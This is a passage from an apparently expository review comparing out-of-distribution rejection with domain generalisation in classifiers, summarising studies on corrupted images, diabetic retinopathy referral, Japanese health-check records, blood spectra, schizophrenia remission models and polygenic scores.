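Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, simulated this problem with everyday photographs. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, at the highest standard severity to images of both known and unknown classes. The table shows average AUROCs for detecting the unknown classes with a network trained on ImageNet.

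| Detector | Original images | All images corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.762 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.910 | 0.507 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

Several detectors that compare images with stored training data performed at chance or well below it. One had an AUROC of 0.263, so rejecting the images it scored highest would remove mostly known classes. But on CIFAR-100, a set of smaller images, detectors of this kind did about as well as those based on softmax confidence, and most in both groups had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.68.

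DART, the researchers' own method, adapts to the images it receives. It begins by using softmax confidence to divide a batch into probably known and probably unknown images, and calculates the average features of each group. If d_known and d_unknown are an image's distances from the two averages, its unfamiliarity score is

o(x) = d_known / (d_known + d_unknown).

DART uses these scores to divide each new batch, then updates the averages. If blur changes both groups of images in the same way, both averages can shift accordingly. DART combines scores from several layers because different corruptions affect different layers.

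DART doesn't need stored training data. Like PQ learning, it needs unlabelled inputs from the new setting, but it comes without a guarantee. Half of every batch in the main tests came from unknown classes, which favoured the method. Lee and colleagues report that tracking can still work when only 1% of images are unknown, provided the two averages start in suitable places. When they mixed all five sets of unknown images, AUROC fell to 0.681. A hospital with many different rare diseases could be closer to that case than to the main tests, and the study didn't test DART on medical scans.

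### Detectors for known hazards

Supporters of detection can reply that many of these tests require one detector to recognise anything unfamiliar, while a hospital often knows which problems it wants to catch. Cao and colleagues' results on unrelated and incorrectly taken images support this reply. The best method on average in their study was a simple classifier trained on the network's features to separate familiar images from examples of unfamiliar ones. It improved as the researchers gave it more varied examples.

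The other experiments also support tailoring a detector. The layered Mahalanobis score did well on medical images after learning from unfamiliar examples. Li and colleagues' "unseen" class worked for objects similar to those in its training set. Even in the study of ink colour, one feature-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.955 for colour charts unlike the lesions, though only 0.637 for ink unlike them. A clinic that mainly wanted to remove images with colour charts might find that detector useful. These figures come from the best settings the researchers tried, so the clinic would still have to test the detector on its own images.

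Knowledge of one artefact can sometimes help with detecting another. Anthony and colleagues used colour charts to find the five feature directions most sensitive to colour, and removed them before looking for ink. This narrowed the gap in detection performance between ink colours for several detectors. Randomly varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, helping some detectors and harming others. Strong variation also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 percentage points.

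An image-quality detector can check directly for blur, poor contrast or the wrong view instead of recognising every possible change. This can still cause needless rejections, as in the Thai clinics. The developer can reduce them by setting the threshold according to how often the classifier is wrong at each level of quality.

New diseases are harder to prepare for because the developer may have no examples. Lai, Lu and colleagues (*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025) try to detect new diseases that resemble known ones by combining visual information at several scales and training on difficult artificial examples. They report better detection than existing methods on three public medical datasets. Artificial examples can make a detector more sensitive to small differences, but how well it detects a real new disease depends on whether that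 disease differs from the known ones in ways similar to the artificial examples.

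## Whether better generalisation makes rejection unnecessary

Detectors miss many new diseases and reject many scans that the model would have classified correctly. A developer might therefore prefer to improve the model and leave out the detector. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the detector is meant to catch.

Better generalisation can most easily replace a detector of new hospitals. The detector stops the model from predicting where it may be inaccurate, so once local tests show that the model is accurate at a new hospital, the detector only discards useful predictions. A better model can't replace a detector of new diseases, because the correct label still isn't among the options it can choose from.

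Whether an error detector is still necessary depends on how many errors the better model makes. Suppose a detector rejects 60% of the model's wrong predictions and 10% of its correct ones, and a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error. The table applies this detector to 1,000 scans of known diseases.

| Accuracy of the model | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
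| 85% | 90 | 85 | 72.5 |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 17.5 |
| 98% | 12 | 98 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | −4.5 |

The detector stops being worthwhile once accuracy passes about 98.2%. If a rejection were only a hundredth as bad as an error, the detector would remain worthwhile up to about 99.8%. So better generalisation can in principle make this kind of rejection unnecessary, but only at an accuracy that few models reach at a new hospital. These thresholds hold only if the detector still catches the same share of errors when the model improves, which it may not.

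### Rejection with robustly trained models

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, varied both strategies in the same study. Because almost every input from a new domain is OOD, they want to reject only the inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Of the nine kinds of classifier they trained, three used ERM with different network designs, and six used methods meant to make a model robust to new domains, such as worst-group training and V-REx. They combined each classifier with each of nine unfamiliarity scores on 32 tasks, for a total of 2,592 experiments. In each task, they kept one domain out of training and tested the classifier on it. The tasks came from six image collections, none of them medical.

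The threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows how much rejection raised accuracy on the new domain, in percentage points, and what share of the new images the system accepted. The figures are medians over test domains and classifiers.

| Image collection | Nearest neighbour: gain | Accepted | Softmax confidence: gain | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 11 | 66% | 7 | 84% |
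| Office and household objects (OfficeHome) | 8 | 82% | 8 | 84% |
| Photographs from four datasets (VLCS) | 2 | 87% | 2 | 93% |
| Wildlife cameras (TerraIncognita) | 32 | 37% | 4 | 85% |
| Six styles of image (DomainNet) | 4 | 85% | 3 | 94% |
| Vehicle interiors (SVIRO) | 4 | 28% | 4 | 60% |

The largest gain came from the wildlife cameras, where accuracy fell particularly sharply at new locations. Suppose a classifier is right about 500 of 1,000 images from a new camera, and rejection has the median effect. The system accepts 370 images and classifies about 303 correctly. It rejects 630, of which about 433 would have been errors and 197 correct. Rejection is worthwhile here if rejecting an image is less than about 69% as bad as misclassifying it, though a biologist would have to look at nearly two thirds of the images. For the vehicle interiors, by contrast, softmax confidence gave the same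 median gain as the nearest-neighbour score while accepting more than twice as many images.

Rejection usually didn't restore the accuracy that the classifiers had on familiar domains. On the wildlife images, accuracy among accepted predictions was still a median of 8 points lower with the nearest-neighbour score and 38 points lower with softmax confidence.

No robust training method was consistently and significantly more accurate than ERM, either on the accepted images or when the classifiers predicted on every image. Specialised training therefore gave developers no reason to drop the detector. But these methods had barely improved generalisation, so the experiment can't show how useful rejection would be for a model that generalised much better. Comparing accuracy on accepted images could also miss a model that accepted more images and was equally accurate on them.

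The researchers then added images of unknown classes to 16 of the test domains, until these made up as much as a quarter of the images. Rejection improved accuracy more as their share grew. ViM benefited most, while softmax confidence and the largest logit were worse at detecting the unknown classes. The choice of classifier had no significant effect on the gain.

Müller and colleagues also tried to choose a threshold that would restore the original accuracy. They used images from the training domains to estimate the chance of error at each score, then rejected new images whose estimated chance of error was above the model's usual error rate. This resembles Chow's rule. With ViM, accepted predictions on the new domain usually reached the original accuracy, but the system accepted few images. With the largest logit, it accepted more images but often fell short of that accuracy, notably on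 the wildlife images. They call the approach tentative because even the ViM version failed on some domains.

### A more accurate model with misleading confidence

A model can generalise well on average and still be poor at identifying which patients to refer. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained networks on labelled photographs from the United States to detect diabetic retinopathy and tested them on photographs from India. The networks referred the patients with the most uncertain predictions first, so performance on the remaining patients should improve as the referral rate rises.

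With an ordinary network, referral raised AUROC on the American photographs from 0.87 to an average of 0.91 across referral rates. On the Indian photographs, AUROC fell from 0.94 without referral to an average of 0.86. It was 0.91 when the network referred half of the patients and 0.82 when the network referred 70%.

The researchers then tried their own version of REMEDIS, the pretraining method that had improved results on new medical data. On the Indian photographs, its AUROC fell from 0.95 without referral to an average of 0.82 across referral rates, while its accuracy rose from 0.89 to an average of 0.90. Doctors would therefore have examined many patients with almost no improvement in the model's accuracy on the rest.

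The cause was a group of healthy patients whom the model confidently classified as ill. Suppose a clinic has 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, and the model misclassifies only 20 of them, all healthy. It gives these 20 higher disease scores than anyone else. Its accuracy is 98% and its AUROC is 1 − 20/500 = 0.96. The clinic refers the 700 patients with the least certain predictions, which leaves 200 ill and 100 healthy patients. All 20 errors remain among these patients, so accuracy falls to 93% and AUROC to 1 − 20/100 = 0.80.

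The researchers traced this confidence to the features. SimCLR, the matching step in REMEDIS, has no information about which details matter for a diagnosis, so differences in contrast or resolution may shape the features more than signs of disease do. In the pretrained network, photographs from the two countries were further apart than photographs of healthy and diseased eyes, and SimCLR had widened the gap between countries. A boundary learned from American patients then put some healthy Indian patients far on the wrong side.

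The researchers tried to get a better estimate of uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, the repeated-run method used on the lung cancer slides. Performance still fell sharply at high referral rates, even when they combined dropout with REMEDIS.

Only two of the ten approaches compared avoided these falls in performance. One replaced SimCLR with domain-adversarial training, which made it harder to tell American from Indian photographs by their features. Compared with a network without medical pretraining or adaptation, it raised average AUROC on the eye images from 0.87 to 0.98 and cut the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates of disease, from 0.104 to 0.039.

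The other approach, split referral, left the model's predictions unchanged and reached an average AUROC of 0.96. It ranks "healthy" and "ill" predictions separately by confidence and refers the same share of each, starting with the least confident. This helps when a shift raises everyone's disease score. Correct "healthy" predictions then look uncertain and wrong "ill" predictions look certain, so a common threshold refers the correct "healthy" predictions first. Split referral wouldn't remove the 20 errors in the example, because they are the most confident "ill" predictions. Srivastava and colleagues show that accuracy rises with the referral rate if, within each predicted label, more confident predictions are more often right.

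The results were similar for chest X-rays from a new hospital. Both repairs raised average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88, and the other methods again got worse at some referral rates.

India wasn't a wholly unseen domain in these tests. The REMEDIS pretraining and the adversarial training used unlabelled photographs from both countries, which makes the adversarial training a form of domain adaptation. Split referral needs no retraining, but the researchers ranked a batch of Indian patients all at once. A clinic that sees patients one at a time would have to set the two thresholds from earlier patients.

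These results are evidence against replacing rejection with a higher AUROC, because REMEDIS still made mistakes and its confidence did little to identify them. They also suggest that better generalisation can make rejection work better, since after the adversarial training the clinic could refer more patients and expect better results on the rest.

### Whether the two aims conflict

Building a network to ignore a change conflicts with detecting that change, as the case for generalisation described. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this conflict with two features, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random errors, so the most accurate classifier ignores x₂.

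Now the model receives the input (1, 1000). The second value is a thousand standard deviations from the mean, so the input is certainly OOD. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about it, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these cases, because x₂ is unrelated to the label in both.

In the earlier example of a scan with two features, the detector could measure the unusual one, x₂. But a neural network may discard x₂ before the layer that the detector uses, in which case even a distance score would fail to flag the input as unfamiliar. Forcing the network to keep x₂ would help the detector, though it could make classification harder, since the network would have to represent variation irrelevant to the label.

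van Amersfoort and colleagues try to balance the two aims with a penalty on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²,

where K_c(x) measures how close the input's features are to the centre of class c. A gradient well above 1 makes the output change too quickly, which can harm generalisation. A gradient near 0 means that the output barely responds to the input. In their experiments, penalising both gave better uncertainty estimates than penalising only large gradients. But the penalty doesn't control every direction. In the example, a network could have a gradient of exactly 1 along x₁ and still ignore x₂ completely. The researchers themselves say that their explanation of why the penalty works is speculative.

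Outlier exposure creates a more direct conflict, because it trains the classifier to be uncertain about a varied set of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on familiar images and caused the loss of more than 10% under covariate shift mentioned earlier. It improved the detection of new classes on most test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers.

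Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, give a theoretical reason for this. For a classifier with K classes, they prove that

G ≥ C − √2 · E[(L − log K)^½] − 2d.

G is the classifier's loss on covariate-shifted images of known classes. L is the detection loss on an image of a new class. Its minimum is log K, reached when the classifier gives all K classes the same probability. The distance d measures how differently the available classifiers can behave on the two groups of images, and C doesn't depend on the classifier. As training lowers L towards log K, the middle term shrinks and the lower limit on G rises.

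The limit matters only if d is small, that is, if new classes and shifted images of known classes are hard to treat differently. This is plausible for a new lung disease that resembles pneumonia, but less so for a photograph of a lorry. The theorem concerns uncertainty in the class probabilities, so it doesn't directly cover a detector that has its own output or is separate from the classifier.

The conflict also depends on how much weight the developer gives to detection. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers and a penalty based on the energy score. At the smallest weight, the detector accepted 14.7% of new-class images, down from 20.6%, and error on noisy images of known classes did not increase. At the largest weight, the detector accepted only 6.1% of new-class images, but the error rate on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 24.4%.

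### Methods that train for both

In Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, Zhang and colleagues' method, the detector uses a different kind of uncertainty from the one that affects the diagnosis. The network predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities, called a Dirichlet distribution, instead of a single set of probabilities. The classifier uses the average of this distribution, while the detector uses its spread. For two classes, Dirichlet distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give the first class an average probability of 90%, but their standard deviations are about 9 and 3 percentage points respectively.

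The developer starts with a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with outliers. In simplified form, the method minimises

L_class + λ max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ KL(p ‖ p₀).

The first term is the usual loss on familiar images. The other two apply to outliers. The second encourages the spread to grow by at least a margin m, from h₀ before fine-tuning to h afterwards. The third penalises changes in the average class probabilities p from their original values p₀, which discourages the network from simply becoming less confident.

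The researchers compared this method with ordinary training, outlier exposure and SCONE, an earlier method that also aims to improve both detection and generalisation. The table shows accuracy on images with added noise and the share of new-class images accepted (FPR@95).

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | New classes accepted | CIFAR-100: accuracy | New classes accepted | ImageNet-200: accuracy | New classes accepted |
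|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% | 45.5% | 22.3% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| SCONE | 78.8% | 7.0% | 56.7% | 47.6% | 74.9% | 52.5% |
| Decoupled Uncertainty Learning | 88.0% | 5.9% | 56.3% | 12.5% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, decoupling the uncertainties gave at least most of the benefit of outlier exposure without its loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the conflict isn't inevitable. On ImageNet-200, which has larger and more varied images, outlier exposure did almost no harm but improved detection only slightly. Even the new method accepted nearly half of the new-class images there.

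Decoupled Uncertainty Learning needs images of other classes for training, but the images don't need labels. A dermatology clinic could use photographs of rare conditions, but the network would have to learn something from them about the conditions it will meet later. The generalisation test in the table used artificial noise, which is a much simpler change than a move to another hospital.

SCONE, which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns from unlabelled "wild" data collected where the model will work. These data mix familiar images, shifted images of known classes and images of new classes. According to Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, SCONE looks for a classifier and detector that

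- minimise the share of wild images with energy E(x) ≤ 0,
- keep the share of familiar images with E(x) ≥ η below a limit α, where η is a negative number,
- keep the classification error on familiar images below a limit τ.

The first aim is to push the wild images towards positive energy, which marks an image as belonging to a new class. The second is to keep the energy of familiar images well below zero. Shifted images of known classes resemble the familiar ones, so they should also end up with negative energy, and the classifier can then label them. Without the margin η, many of them would have positive energy and be mistaken for new classes.

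In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SCONE reduced accuracy by nearly 9 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images but improved it slightly on CIFAR-100. Its results probably depend on how well the wild data represent the shift. Like PQ learning, SCONE needs unlabelled data from the new hospital.

Temp-SCONE extends the method to data that change over time. It tracks the share of predictions with confidence below a set level, and adds a penalty if this share changes too much from one period to the next. To calculate the penalty, it needs separate sets of familiar and covariate-shifted images for each period, with labels for the familiar ones. A hospital with unlabelled scans wouldn't know which showed known diseases, so it would have to sort some first.

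Naiknaware and colleagues report that Temp-SCONE was more accurate than SCONE on noisy images when the data changed gradually, as in American school portraits taken over a century, but detection improved less consistently. Both methods failed when the data switched from CIFAR-10 to Imagenette, which has different classes. With a convolutional network, accuracy on clean images fell from about 93% to 5%, which is below chance for ten classes, and the share of new-class images accepted rose from under 5% to 96%. A penalty that keeps confidence steady can help a model handle gradual wear in a scanner, but not a change this large.

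SODIUM is designed to train a classifier both to generalise and to reject, without any data from the new domain. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains*, use a network that separates each training image into content and style. They combine the content with a random style to make a new image, and train the classifier to produce the same features for both images. They also mix the content of images from different classes to create artificial outliers, and train the classifier to give these a higher energy than familiar images.

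Wang and colleagues report that their method detects new classes in unseen domains better than existing detectors combined with domain generalisation methods, with comparable accuracy on known classes. It needs no target data, so it suits a hospital that has to use a model from the first day. But it assumes that content and style can be separated, which is doubtful for the colour of a mole. It also assumes that mixtures of known classes resemble new ones, though a rare disease needn't look like a mixture of two common ones.

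### What larger pretrained models change

Foundation models reduce the conflict between generalising and rejecting, because broad pretraining tends to help with both. They still need a way to reject new classes, since even the largest network Li and colleagues tested missed many of them.

A model that compares images with written descriptions may be able to diagnose a new disease instead of rejecting it. If a hospital expects glaucoma, it can add a description of the disease to the model's list of diagnoses without collecting labelled photographs. Glaucoma is then a known class. If the model recognises it accurately from the description, better generalisation could replace part of a new-disease detector. But someone has to think of the disease first, so the system still needs a way to reject diseases that nobody listed.

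## Genetic risk, molecular profiles and drug response

Precision medicine bases care on a patient's own biology and history rather than on what works for the average patient with the same diagnosis. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) write in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* that one of its goals is to predict who will respond to which treatment. The models usually learn from blood tests, genes or symptom ratings, and such data make it hard both to generalise to new domains and to reject unfamiliar cases. A study may have hundreds of measurements per patient but only a few hundred patients, so a model can easily learn chance patterns that don't recur elsewhere. A change of laboratory or instrument can shift many measurements at once. A detector that rejects patients with unusual profiles could also exclude those who most need tailored treatment.

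Distance scores also become less useful with many measurements, because a small shift in all of them can raise the score more than one extreme result does. Suppose a detector adds up squared distances over 334 independent measurements, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data, and its threshold accepts 95% of familiar patients. It has only about a 22% chance of rejecting a patient with one result five standard deviations from the mean. But if a new laboratory's results all come out half a standard deviation too high, it rejects about 90% of that laboratory's ordinary patients.

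### Screening health-check records in Japan

Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024) tested rejection on records of this kind in *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem*. They trained models on health checks from Hirosaki, in northern Japan, to predict who would develop diabetes, dyslipidaemia (abnormal blood fats) or high blood pressure within a year. They then applied the models to people from Wakayama, who were about ten years older on average. AUROC was lower in Wakayama by 0.11 for diabetes, 0.09 for dyslipidaemia and 0.02 for high blood pressure.

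Their method, ODROP, adds a detector trained on the Hirosaki records alone. They compared five scores. One is the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder. Two use an ensemble of five networks, and measure either the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities or

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. This difference is zero if all five networks give a person a 50% risk, and large if some give 10% and others 90%. The remaining two scores are the energy score and GEM, which is based on distances to the class means in a network's features.

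The researchers rejected up to 40% of the Wakayama records, starting with the least familiar, and calculated AUROC for the rest. The table shows the best result for each disease. The figure of 0.81 follows from the reported differences between the two cohorts.

| Disease | New cases in Wakayama | AUROC without rejection | Best detector | Highest AUROC | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 12 of 312 | 0.80 | Autoencoder | 0.90 | 31.1% |
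| Dyslipidaemia | 22 of 93 | 0.70 | Autoencoder | 0.76 | 34% |
| High blood pressure | 33 of 179 | about 0.81 | Ensemble | 0.875 | 30.7% |

Only the autoencoder raised AUROC for diabetes, and it barely changed the result for high blood pressure. The energy score, designed for images, didn't raise AUROC for any of the three diseases, and GEM did worse. When the researchers tested the method on people from Hirosaki itself, the largest gains were only 0.015 to 0.021, so rejection seemed to help mainly when there was a shift.

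The diabetes result is very uncertain because it rests on only 12 cases. Moving one case from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08, which is most of the reported gain. By a standard formula, the starting AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08. The researchers also chose the highest point on the Wakayama curve after seeing the outcomes. A clinic would have to choose its threshold in advance, so it would probably gain less.

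Among the people in Wakayama who developed diabetes, those the detector rejected had lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. HbA1c also had the largest influence on the model's predictions for these people, so the detector seems to have removed some of the cases the model was likely to miss.

Suppose nine of the 12 people who develop diabetes each have a higher risk score than 95% of the people who don't, while the other three each outrank only 35%. AUROC is then 0.80. If the detector rejects two of those three and a representative sample of the people without diabetes, AUROC rises to 0.89, although the model ranks nobody better than before. Being rejected benefits the two people only if a doctor examines them some other way.

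Some of the rejections may also have had little to do with the model's predictions. The detectors were trained on all 334 items, while each disease model used only 20. People in Wakayama, for instance, reported much more broken sleep. Only 23% said that needing the toilet never gave them trouble sleeping, compared with 68% in Hirosaki. An autoencoder may flag such answers as unfamiliar, but the diabetes model's only question about sleep concerned drowsiness at work, which the two groups answered similarly. A detector restricted to the model's 20 inputs would avoid these rejections, though it might miss other signs of a different population.

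Tosaki and colleagues didn't test a generalisation method on the Wakayama records. They object that such methods require retraining and sharing data between sites. But a developer can sometimes prepare a model for new conditions without data from the new site.

### Building laboratory variation into training

Eissa, Huber and colleagues (2024) describe one way to do this in *CODI*, using infrared spectra of blood, which record how much light a sample absorbs at many wavelengths. The spectrum depends on the mixture of molecules in the blood, so it can serve as a molecular fingerprint, but it also varies with sample handling and the condition of the instrument.

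The method measures this variation separately and adds it to the training data. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be two spectra that differ for a reason unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the same control sample measured before and after a repair. Apart from scaling, CODI turns a training spectrum x into a simulated one,

x′ = x + Σᵢ zᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ),

where each zᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution. The simulated spectrum keeps the label of x. Eissa and colleagues modelled four sources of variation: changes within a person over time, differences between clinical studies, laboratory conditions and instrument noise.

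The first test was whether a classifier could recognise people from a later blood sample after seeing only one earlier sample from each. Simulated spectra raised accuracy from 53% to 82% in a group of 31 people, from 26% to 76% in a group of 44, and from 3% to 52% in a group of 2,015. Most of the benefit came from simulating changes within a person and in laboratory conditions. Generic augmentation, such as random noise, helped significantly less.

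CODI also handled a change of sample type. A classifier trained on plasma classified only 34% of serum samples correctly. Accuracy rose to 89% after the researchers added differences between plasma and serum that they had measured in other people.

Recognising a person is easier to test than diagnosing a disease but less useful to a doctor, so the researchers also tried to detect four cancers. They measured the test samples separately from the training samples, after the instrument had been serviced and some of its parts replaced. Ordinary classifiers did worse on the new measurements than in cross-validation. CODI improved the results for all four cancers and recovered nearly all of the loss for lung cancer. In another cohort, it helped most with detecting dyslipidaemia and type 2 diabetes when there were few training samples, but gave no clear advantage for prediabetes or high blood pressure.

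More real data can make the method unnecessary. In the group of 31, CODI helped when the classifier had up to three earlier samples per person but not when it had four or more. The developer also has to know the sources of variation in advance, and adding too much variation made recognition worse. If the added variation comes from changes within a person, and some of those changes are early signs of disease, training on the simulated spectra risks making the classifier ignore them.

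These experiments compare training methods, so they show that generalisation helped but not how well a detector would have worked on the same spectra. People were about as recognisable by their fingerprints after eight years as after two, although few gave samples that late. This stability suggests that a clinic could use a detector to compare a patient's new sample with their own earlier ones. The detector would then not flag a patient for having always differed from the training population, but it might flag a change in their blood.

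### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Treatment response is harder to predict, partly because it depends on more than the patient's measurements. Chekroud and colleagues used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with four-week results for 1,513 people with schizophrenia. They trained an elastic net on 217 variables to predict remission. An elastic net is a regression method that shrinks the influence of weak predictors. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

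| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients as in training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Training on four trials at once is the simplest form of domain generalisation, and here it did no better than training on one. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right data, or that outcomes may depend on circumstances such as recruitment and treatment procedures. These circumstances are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effect.

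In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that the models failed because they had too many predictors for the number of patients. To test this, they drew training and test patients from the same pool of 18 trials, so that differences between trials couldn't cause a failure. They used 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received an antipsychotic or a placebo. They then added columns of random numbers until there were as many predictors as in the earlier study. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.54 for the elastic net and from 0.61 to 0.53 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

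Useless predictors are therefore enough to produce a failure like the one Chekroud and colleagues reported. This doesn't prove that such predictors caused that failure, since real variables are rarely pure noise. Hieronymus and colleagues also had some success on new trials. A combination of five models, trained on 4,384 patients with 33 predictors, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68 on three unseen trials. When they left out each of the 18 original trials in turn, results for 16 were within the range expected for randomly chosen patients. They had picked the 33 predictors partly because these did well in earlier analyses, so some of the results may be better than they would be on entirely new data.

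*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports successful transfer. Its models predicted remission after three months in 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on one group and tested on the other had a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%, similar to their accuracy within each group. A version with only eight or nine variables reached 65.3%.

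These models generalise, but they are still weak. In the three new trials, 39% of patients reached remission. At that rate, about 57% of the patients predicted to recover will do so if a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 68%, and about 43% if both are 54%. Predicting recovery also doesn't show which drug to choose. Among patients with results in the 18 trials, 36.4% of those on an antipsychotic and 31.1% of those on a placebo were in remission after four weeks, so many of the patients who recovered on a drug might have recovered without it.

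A detector that rejected unfamiliar patients would have helped the failed models if they had been accurate for patients who resembled the training group and wrong about the rest. This is unlikely, because Chekroud and colleagues found little evidence of transfer even between the most similar trials. If a model is right about 54% of patients whether they are familiar or not, rejecting the unfamiliar half leaves its accuracy at 54%. A detector that uses only patients' measurements also can't identify differences in how a trial recruited or treated them. Here, using fewer predictors and more training patients improved generalisation more than pooling a few trials had.

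### Polygenic scores and genetic distance

Polygenic scores allow a closer comparison of the two strategies, because researchers can measure both how far a person is from the training data and what happens when they change those data. A polygenic score estimates a person's genetic tendency towards a trait or disease:

score = Σⱼ xⱼbⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the number of copies of genetic variant j the person carries, usually standardised, and bⱼ is the variant's estimated effect. The estimates come from a genome-wide association study, which looks for variants that tend to occur with the trait in a large group of people. These groups have been mostly of European ancestry. *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations* found that 67% of studies of polygenic scores from 2008 to 2017 included only people of European ancestry.

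A score can lose accuracy in another population even if the biology is the same. The variation between people that a variant explains is proportional to 2p(1 − p)bⱼ², where p is the variant's frequency and bⱼ is its effect, so a variant with a frequency of 30% in the training population and 3% in another explains about a seventh as much variation in the second. Many variants in a score are also only markers that tend to be inherited with the variant that has the effect, and this link can be weaker in another population. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* that these two causes explain 70% to 80% of the loss of accuracy when European scores for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes are used in people of African ancestry.

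Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied this loss person by person in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 people from the UK Biobank whom the researchers labelled white British, then applied them to 36,778 people in Los Angeles. They summarised each person's genes with 20 numbers, the main directions in which the training population varies, and measured the distance from the centre of the training data. For each person they also estimated

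r² = 1 − (remaining uncertainty about the genetic value) / (variance of the genetic value).

The average correlation between distance and r² was −0.95. Even among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the furthest tenth than for the closest tenth. For height, average accuracy was 0.71 for both the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino people and the furthest tenth of people with European ancestry. A rule that accepted or rejected people by ancestry label would treat these two groups differently despite their equal average accuracy.

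This r² is an expected accuracy that assumes variants have the same effects in everyone. Under a simple genetic model, its formula includes a measure of distance, so a strong correlation with distance is partly built in. Ding and colleagues also grouped people by distance and found that the score predicted measured height less well in the more distant groups.

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) challenge the use of genetic distance to predict errors for individuals. They built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 people in the UK Biobank and measured the scores' errors for 69,500 others. For height, distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error. For most traits, a measure of local deprivation explained more than distance did, though never more than 0.53%.

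Both findings can be true, because a trend in averages may be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose half of a population is near the training data and half is far from it. Prediction errors are normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 0.6 in the near half and 0.8 in the far half. The average squared error is a third higher in the far half, yet distance explains only about 1% of the variation in squared error, because errors vary so much within each half.

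If an error larger than 1 in either direction counts as serious, about 20% of predictions are seriously wrong in the near half and 26% in the far half, or 23% overall. Rejecting everyone in the far half would lower the rate of serious errors from 23% to 20% and leave half of the population without a score. Distance is a reasonable guide to where a score needs improvement, but a poor way to identify the people whose scores are wrong.

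How a score's accuracy changes with distance from the training data also depends on the trait. Wang and colleagues found that scores for white blood cell traits became almost useless a short distance from the training data, while scores for weight worked best at intermediate distances. They suspect that variants affecting the immune system have changed quickly during evolution. When they re-estimated the effects in people fairly close to the training group, 31.7% of the variants in the score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, had the opposite effect, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat. Using one distance threshold for every score would therefore mean accepting some useless predictions and rejecting some good ones.

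### Rejection, a wider interval or more data

Rejection makes most sense when a score is close to useless for a group and the clinic has something better to use. A doctor who ignores a polygenic score can still consider age, family history and other risk factors. But standard risk calculators can also be inaccurate for populations they weren't developed for. Ding and colleagues mention a breast cancer model developed for women of European descent in the United States that overestimated the risk for older Korean women. A distance threshold would also mainly reject scores for people whom earlier studies left out, similar to the unequal rejection in image screening.

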